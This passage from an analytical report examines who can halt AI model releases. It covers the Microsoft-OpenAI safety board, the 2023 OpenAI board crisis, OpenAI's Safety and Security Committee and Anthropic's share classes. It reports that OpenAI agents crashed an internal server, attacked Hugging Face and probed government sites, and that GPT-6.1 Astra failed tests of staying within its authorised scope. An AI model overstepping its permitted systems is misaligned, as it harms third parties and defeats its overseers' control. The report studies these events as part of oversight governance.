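A distributor that receives the model itself, not just access to it, can also change it. Outsiders discussing the partnership online speculated that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4 and trained it separately for Bing. They pointed out that OpenAI finished the main training in August 2022 and then spent about six months refining the model with human feedback, and that Bing's chatbot tended to repeat itself, as less refined models do. If they were right, the DSB would have learned little about Bing's version by reviewing OpenAI's finished one, because the two companies would have given the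 same model different safety training.

### Microsoft's rights since 2019

The contracts between the two companies mattered to the DSB because they determined what Microsoft could do with a model if OpenAI decided to hold it back. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Microsoft's licences covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The post tentatively concludes that OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft until it reached AGI, though a later edit adds doubt about whether Microsoft received them as soon as they existed.

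On that reading, OpenAI could have judged a model too dangerous to release while Microsoft held a copy and a licence to use it. The main concern in the post is that a system could cause a catastrophe well before it outperformed people at most work, so the exclusion of AGI would come too late to help. The definition of AGI also mattered commercially, because OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its newest systems by announcing that it had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

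Microsoft did reportedly obtain one explicit veto when it first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, his notes show that he had pressed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under the clause, if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would have to stop competing and give its resources to that rival. As the deal closed, Amodei found that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

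This claim comes from the notes of a man who now competes with OpenAI, and it has passed through two publications. If it is accurate, Microsoft's strongest right over OpenAI's safety commitments was the right to keep OpenAI competing. An investor would understandably want that right, because Microsoft had invested to own part of a business and the clause would have let OpenAI give that business's resources to someone else. More generally, investors with a right to block decisions can also use it to block a decision to stop.

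Later deals changed what Microsoft stood to earn. Schizer testified that the $10 billion investment in 2023 increased its financial stake and its share of OpenAI's future revenue. In 2025 the two companies announced a non-binding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership while they worked on a definitive agreement. OpenAI completed its conversion to a new for-profit structure that October. According to Schizer, the conversion restructured Microsoft's stake and expanded its claim on revenue if OpenAI achieves AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off under the earlier terms. This gives Microsoft more reason to welcome AGI and perhaps makes it less tolerant of anyone who wants to slow down.

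Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in both deals without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission that it could not afford. For a model release, the money they argued about matters less than which of OpenAI's models Microsoft may use, whether Microsoft may launch one that OpenAI has held back, and who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI. Those questions now depend on the 2025 agreement and any later amendment.

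### Does the board still exist?

It is unclear whether the DSB still meets. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to "evolve over time". The short joint statement on the 2025 memorandum refers to a "shared commitment to safety" but does not mention the board. The approval steps in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework all take place inside the company. OpenAI also formed its own Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told reporters that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to Fortune (2025).

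If the DSB has lapsed, Microsoft can still review its own products and decline to sell a model it considers unsafe. OpenAI would have lost more, because the DSB gave it a formal way to object when Microsoft wanted to launch a product built on one of its models.

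## November 2023: OpenAI's board against its investors and staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, which it had the legal right to do. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff made the board reverse the decision within five days, though none of them had a legal right to block it. Microsoft's contracts, for example, gave it no vote on who ran OpenAI.

### A company with investors but no votes for them

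OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its directors had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they wanted, so they moved the business into a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors controlled that company too. They chose their own successors, and only they could remove a director (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Microsoft came to own 49% of the company but had no director on the board.

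The company also capped its investors' and employees' profits, with anything above the cap to go to the nonprofit. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, gives the cap for the first investors as 100 times their investment, and mentions a rumour that Microsoft's first $1 billion was capped at 20 times. An early investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and some critics thought the caps were too high to matter.

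OpenAI warned investors in writing that they might lose their whole investment and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation". Its duty to its mission, safe artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone, came before any duty to make a profit. Most of the directors held no equity. Their formal powers went beyond vetoing a release. They could also dismiss whoever had proposed it or even close the company, and they owed investors no duty to avoid any resulting losses.

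### From dismissal to return

On the morning of Friday 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND. At noon Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did, and said that day that it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leadership.

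Microsoft privately pressed the board to bring Altman back. By Saturday other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were doing the same, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

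On Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had helped remove Altman but now said publicly that he regretted it.

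The board gave way on Wednesday 22 November and reinstated Altman, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on the board and two new directors joined him, while the others who had voted for the dismissal left. Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### How people without votes won

Microsoft's job offer probably weakened the board's position the most. Without it, employees who resigned would have had to look for work separately, and many might have stayed. Microsoft offered to employ them together, and it had the money and computers they needed to continue their work, as well as rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The board could therefore keep control of OpenAI and still lose nearly everyone who knew how to build its models.

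The staff had money at stake as well as jobs. TIME put OpenAI's value before the crisis at more than $80 billion and noted that its employees held valuable equity. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of shares from the staff, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Fried and Reiter cite an article in the *Harvard Law Review* that calls employees with equity "superstakeholders", because they may care more about profit than about a company's social mission. But some employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had explained so little, and others perhaps because nearly everyone around them had.

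OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing, so Microsoft did not need to threaten the board openly. The directors knew that if Microsoft moved its support to Altman's new team, OpenAI would struggle to train its next model or even serve its existing customers. Weiss compares this with the way venture investors have long controlled start-ups by providing money in stages, so that a company that has nearly run out must listen to them regardless of its charter. During the crisis, some of OpenAI's investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to find new investors.

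Investors used their money as leverage again a year later, this time against the profit cap. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with an ordinary for-profit corporation, according to Fried and Reiter. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would also have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval the directors needed to give up that control, insisted that the nonprofit keep it. The deal completed in October 2025 therefore removed the cap but left the nonprofit in charge.

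The 2025 structure does let holders of two-thirds of the shares not held by the nonprofit remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve-month period. But the nonprofit picks the replacements, so investors have little reason to use this power.

### What the directors had not heard

The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". For example, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fried and Reiter, the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release only afterwards. They also had doubts about what Altman had told them about safety approvals by the joint board with Microsoft.

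If the report about ChatGPT is right, the board's powers over releases were of little use that month. The directors could have ordered a delay, but nobody had told them that a release was planned.

Accounts differ on why the board dismissed Altman. Journalists reported that some directors worried about how fast he was turning research into products. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper she had written that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

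These explanations overlap, because a board that stops believing the chief executive's account of what is safe has a safety problem even if no particular product worries it. Still, nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a particular model in November 2023. They used their general power over management, and the crisis tested that power. Investors and staff might have reacted differently to an order to delay one model by six weeks, because it would have threatened neither Altman's job nor the company's survival.

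### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody else and may sacrifice investors' profits for a public mission. The usual complaint is that such people will do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors' money and its founders and staff want their equity to grow. Fried and Reiter accept this but also see the opposite danger. No one can pay guardians according to how much humanity benefits, and investors cannot dismiss them, so nothing restrains a guardian with poor judgment. Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" for investors and the mission.

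Their main evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's. Independent directors who elected one another held nine of the eleven board seats, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's operations and finances. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The directors say that they objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open.

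The dispute became public in July 2021, when the directors decided not to renew the Israeli licence. Against their wishes, the chief executive added a promise to the announcement saying the ice cream would stay in Israel. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee sued, and Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him the permanent rights. The directors had a contractual power to block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged harmful to the brand, but they went to court only after the transfer had closed, when a court order could no longer prevent it.

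Fried and Reiter think OpenAI followed the same pattern. The directors nearly wiped out its investors, Altman returned, and Sutskever and Murati, described in the paper as among the most safety-minded researchers, later founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that firing Altman may well have made OpenAI less safe.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than "double trouble" implies. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, a longer period in which more unrelated news could have moved the price. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

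OpenAI's investors had a bad week but did not lose their money. The whole company was later worth about $500 billion, judging by the value of the nonprofit's stake. It is hard to know whether the crisis caused the researchers to leave, and Fried and Reiter say only that it may have caused or hastened their departures. Murati left almost a year later. Altman would have stayed in charge anyway if the directors had done nothing.

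The Vermont factory case seems a better guide to a release veto than either of these crises. There, the directors objected privately to a single decision before Unilever had carried it out, and Unilever could tolerate the consequences of giving way.

### If investors do not count the harm

The case for guardians is that investors have little financial reason to count harm to the public. Dario Amodei made this argument to TIME about Anthropic's own structure, saying that markets handle many things very well, but not the risk of AI acting on its own or threats to national security. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said that launching sooner lets a company earn more from having the best model on the market, but gives its safety researchers less time to test and become confident. He did not want the company to be "railroaded" into a launch.

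Weiss accepts that people with no financial stake have fewer reasons to act against the public interest, but doubts that this is enough. Outsiders may know less about the technology than the founders they oversee, and so misjudge a risk they want to prevent. He uses a simple model to show that they can also give in to pressure without being corrupt or weak.

Suppose a guardian who cares only about the public good controls a start-up with one product. A safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10 points but make it less profitable. The start-up's only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. If the guardian refuses, the start-up closes and the value to society is 0.

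| Value without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice if left alone | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

The guardian never releases a product that does net harm, but in the last row the public still loses 10 points because the guardian sensibly prefers a flawed product to none. Only someone willing to let the company fail regardless could ignore the investor, and Weiss thinks such a person would harm society by withholding useful products. The director who told Kwon that OpenAI's destruction might serve its mission came close to that position.

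OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position than Weiss's guardian because closing the company would not have stopped its work, and Microsoft was ready to hire the staff and continue. If a rival will release the same product without the safety feature, refusal gives society −15 and −5 in the first two rows instead of 0, the same as surrender. A guardian then cannot prevent harm by refusing, and has a reason to stay in charge and bargain for whatever safeguards the investor will accept.

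Weiss also doubts that capping profits would have made Microsoft more patient. A cap on a strategic investor's shares does not limit the cloud fees it earns or its early access to technology. The cap could make ordinary investors less patient. Stricter safety work costs money now and may pay off later, but investors who cannot keep the largest gains have less reason to wait for them.

Weiss's model explains November 2023 better than the theory that guardians do too much. The directors were free to start a fight that threatened the whole company, as Fried and Reiter fear, but they lost it because they did not control the staff or the computers. The directors might never have started it if investors had been able to dismiss them, much as a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can override its trust. That would have protected the investors but would not have helped a board that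 had found a real danger.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate it, and they do not claim that society would be better off without guardians. But they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because competitors without them will take up any profitable product that a guarded company gives up. Toner and McCauley, who had left OpenAI's board, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-regulation will prove unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives" and that governments must take an active part.

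## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A month after the boardroom crisis of November 2023, OpenAI gave its directors the power to reverse release decisions. That power now rests mainly with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep it.

### From test results to a decision

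According to OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a cross-functional group of company leaders that assesses each model for OpenAI's management. It also approves the threat models, which set out how a model could lead to severe harm.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large attacks, for instance by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

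Stokel-Walker explains that after the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. For a Critical model, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

The SAG is not independent of the chief executive, whom it advises. Under the first version of the framework, the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. If this is still so, Altman chooses his advisers and can overrule them, and the SSC is the first body in the chain that does not report to him.

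The SAG also depends on the staff who run the tests. Alex Goryachev, a blogger citing the *Financial Times*, writes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in 2026 and spread its work on biological and cyber risks across other teams. His account is second-hand, and the change doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. But the SAG may now have to collect evidence from several managers who also have other work.

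### How the committee gained its powers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, the Preparedness team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). According to The Edge Singapore, the team planned to report monthly, and the SAG would send its recommendations to both Altman and the board. The directors would therefore no longer have to rely on Altman to relay the safety staff's views.

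The launch of GPT-4o the following spring left them little time to object. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the new safety tests into about a week so that OpenAI could launch in mid-May. Some said they had felt pressure to meet a date management had already chosen, and that invitations to a launch party went out before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A week may be enough for a model only slightly more capable than its predecessor. But if a company sets the launch date before it has the test results, directors who want more tests have to call off the launch, and may have only days to do so.

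The board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the GPT-4o launch. Its members were four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, and five senior technical staff (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman sat on it even though it was meant to examine his decisions. He was still a member when Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined that summer, according to OpenAI's announcement.

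OpenAI dealt with this conflict in September. Its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that Kolter would chair an independent committee whose other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. The committee and the full board received "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The committee would also see reports on models after their release and approve a new framework setting the criteria for launches. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of one model, o1. The board defined the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

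### What the attorneys general secured

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required it to keep the committee as a condition of not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that sets out California's terms. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection instead, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made to obtain it.

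Under both sets of terms, the committee may require safety measures, and these can go as far as stopping a model's release. It may do this even when the model falls within the risk limits that OpenAI has set for a launch.

The second part matters because OpenAI can rewrite its thresholds, and because a model can be dangerous in ways they don't cover. A chatbot that damages its users' mental health, for example, might not cross any of the thresholds for biology, cybersecurity or AI research. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune, that his committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". If that includes mental health, the committee could stop such a chatbot too.

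California also obtained a promise that the nonprofit and the commercial company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This may be stronger than the power to require safety measures, which stops a launch only if the committee acts. If the approval right covers every major release, the company would need the committee's consent for each one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI has neither published the contract nor explained how it interprets "safety and security". So it is unclear whether an ordinary release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

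The commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. A director should therefore not oppose a delay on the grounds that it would cost shareholders money. But a director could argue that falling behind a less careful rival would harm the mission, so commercial considerations can still affect the decision.

The nonprofit has some consent rights of the kind investors negotiate, for example over a sale of material assets or a change to the company's stated mission. Like the consent rights in a standard venture charter, these do not cover model releases. The committee's ability to stop a release comes from its separate powers.

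### Who sits on the committee

Kolter may not join the commercial company's board while he chairs the SSC. At the time of the restructuring, he was the only director of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The other three members of his committee sat on both boards, so as foundation directors they might have to block a release they had reason to want as company directors.

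By September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and nine still sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, D'Angelo, sits on the SSC and runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The training may remind them whom they are acting for, but it doesn't remove their commercial ties.

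The foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant for more, which takes effect only if the shares rise at least tenfold in value within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions towards speed. The effect on any one release is probably small, since a delay of a few weeks matters little over fifteen years, but it might be noticeable if the committee often caused long delays.

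Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests, and he has advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the foundation's board and the commercial company's board. Stokel-Walker describes him as only a non-voting observer on the commercial board, which is probably right, since Christiano's statement mentions only the foundation's board.

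Christiano's exact role matters because the attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. Delaware asked for two such directors, including Kolter, and Christiano is the second. California's wording requires a "current NFP director" in addition to Kolter. Under a literal reading, Christiano would not count, because he was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. He does serve the clause's evident purpose, so California's attorney general may not object.

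Christiano is the committee's second specialist in AI safety and its second member without a vote on the commercial board. If nobody else has joined or left, members who sit on both boards still have a three-to-two majority.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining the board neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices.

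A member with those views may well ask for delays that others would not. But a commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a copy of the statement on the forum LessWrong, argued that links with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Christiano replied that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is difficult to apply to the SSC because the public sees so little of its work.

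### What the committee is entitled to know

Kolter may attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and its committees. He is entitled to all the information regularly shared with that board and anything else its directors receive about safety and security. These rights are good, but they depend on what management tells the commercial board. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it happened, and a right to see the board's papers would not have helped them.

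Another clause could fill some of the gap by requiring the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to have a model retested or to question the engineers who tested it.

It would need people to do that work. At Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI in May 2026, Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the business whose models the committee reviews. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called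 the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's duties, but his answer gives the nonprofit little role in checking the company's work.

The Hugging Face attack shows why staff and information matter. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

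The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring if it had known about the earlier incidents. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation into the attack.

### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither the attorney general nor OpenAI can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general can act through her general authority over charities, in which she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". The memorandum applies only to California's attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee or member of the public who thought the committee had approved a dangerous model could complain to either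 state's attorney general but could not enforce the memorandum.

In principle, the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain bases this on the foundation directors' legal duty to the mission. But intervening before a launch would be hard, because OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission, but not of a model release. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for equivalent meetings with the SSC.

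The agreements therefore protect the committee's authority better than they ensure its use. Even that protection is incomplete, because OpenAI must tell the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause doesn't require the attorney general's approval. Removing the power to halt releases would conflict with the promise that the committee "will continue to have" it, and would probably lead to a lawsuit. A subtler change, such as a narrower definition of a safety issue, would be harder to challenge.

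A planned stock market listing could also affect the committee. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which only the nonprofit's board can give up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares' powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

The Preparedness Framework has less legal force than the memorandum. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow the safety framework it publishes under state law. For that purpose, OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework, which overlaps with but differs from the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version and notes that it omits the commitment to stop developing a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach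 and goes beyond what the law requires. If so, the state would find it hardest to enforce the commitments that go beyond the law.

### Two formal requests for delay

In October 2025 Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory". He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Seven months later, Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or requested more data before its final review, and models had come out later as a result. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the court transcript, and Lopatto and Field, who were covering the trial, reported the same two requests.

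Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most of what is known about release decisions, because he was under oath and had taken part in them. But the trial was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, so he had an interest in showing that his committee worked. He apparently did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. It is also unclear whether the committee acted because of a failed test, an unfinished report or something smaller. The word "requested" could mean either that the committee used a veto or that it asked management to wait, though in practice the difference matters only when management refuses.

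The delays he had in mind may include one from July 2025, when Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it the following week. Altman said his team needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas". The SSC may have asked for this delay, or management may have decided alone. Altman would probably have announced it in either case, so his announcement doesn't show who made the decision.

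### Releasing GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. Its tests had never produced such a result before. The company would expand testing and slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

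On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also announced new security controls, including more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that these controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Much of the work on Astra remained on hold until it met the new requirements. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

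OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

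Less than four weeks had passed since OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. Whether OpenAI followed its own rules depends on what "specified" means in the framework's rule on halting Critical models. OpenAI can argue that it specified the safeguards in August, stopped the work that fell short of them, and restricted the most dangerous features before release. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework still had no Critical standard when OpenAI classified the model, although the company had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level.

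The objection is serious even if OpenAI's safeguards were good. The company wrote the standard when the product it would apply to was already finished or nearly finished, which is when the temptation to be lenient is greatest. The SSC was in a position to check this. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its framework for launches, so it would have been natural for the committee to approve the new standard too. It is not publicly known whether it did, or whether it asked for the restrictions on Astra's features.

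Those restrictions also show that a safety body may decide more than whether to allow a launch. The committee can require a safeguard as a condition of release, and a company would usually rather release a product with fewer features than none at all. But the restrictions have to work, and OpenAI can relax them later. If the committee reviewed only the original launch, it might have no say when the company widened access.

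### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

Staying within scope means doing only what the user has permitted, and only on permitted systems. For instance, a model asked to look for weaknesses in one company's test server should not break into another server just because the answer might be there. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had good reason to take such a failure seriously. It is unclear how often GPT-6.1 Astra went out of scope, or what result would have been good enough for release.

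The framework has no capability threshold for this kind of failure. Its three main categories measure what a model can do, whereas a scope test measures what it does without permission. The nearest provision covers models that have reached High or Critical in some category. OpenAI may need a separate report on these models' safeguards against misalignment, which here means acting against their developers' intentions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, the SAG would have had grounds to object. If the SAG had not objected, the SSC could still have used its power to halt a model that meets the thresholds.

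It is also unclear who made the decision. Management can shelve a model on its own, because neither the framework nor the memorandum requires the committee to approve a decision not to launch. The SAG may have recommended it, or the committee may have told management that it would not approve the release. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks before the news came out, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the outcome.

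OpenAI's other decisions at the time suggest that management had its own reasons to shelve Astra. A few days earlier, the company had said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Having stopped training its best models because agents had escaped their limits, OpenAI could hardly release a new model that had failed a test of whether it stayed within its limits.

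After shelving the public release, OpenAI could still train the model further and release it later, perhaps under another name, which would make the decision a delay. It could also use the model internally once the pause ended.

### Did the veto work in advance?

Managers may have shelved Astra because they expected the committee to refuse its release, in which case the committee did not have to use its power. Kolter's testimony gives this explanation some support, because he said that the committee's questions had delayed models without a formal request. His reference to a "final review" also suggests that the committee normally reviews models before launch, so managers would have to consider its likely objections.

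The other explanation is that management stopped the launch for its own reasons. Another attack by one of OpenAI's models could have brought lawsuits, driven away customers and made a stock market listing harder. Management would have had those reasons even without the committee. If so, the shelving is not evidence of whether the SSC could stop a model that Altman wanted to release.

The second explanation is safer for GPT-6.1 Astra because it relies only on what is already known about OpenAI's troubles that September, while the first relies on an influence that nobody has documented. Both could be true. A chief executive who already had doubts about a model might have dropped it more readily because he expected a difficult meeting with the committee.

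Written records could settle much of this. If the committee sent questions about the scope tests before management changed its plans, that would support the first explanation. So would a SAG recommendation that cited the committee's likely view. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed models. OpenAI could disclose this without helping attackers, since the date of a request and the length of a delay reveal little about how a model works.

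The committee's veto has been partly tested, because by Kolter's account OpenAI delayed two models when the committee asked. But he also said that nobody resisted, so those cases do not show what would happen if management did. A stronger test would be a model that management was determined to sell, with customers waiting and a rival about to launch. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, came closer to that than GPT-6.1 did.

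## Anthropic: who elects the board and who approves a release

A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's directors. Two Anthropic executives normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas at OpenAI a committee of directors can halt a release. Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a release only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

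Outsiders learned much more about how Anthropic is governed in October 2026, when the company filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, along with its proposed charter and the trust agreement. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

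### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Two give their holders a share of the company's profits, and the other three give only voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
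| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

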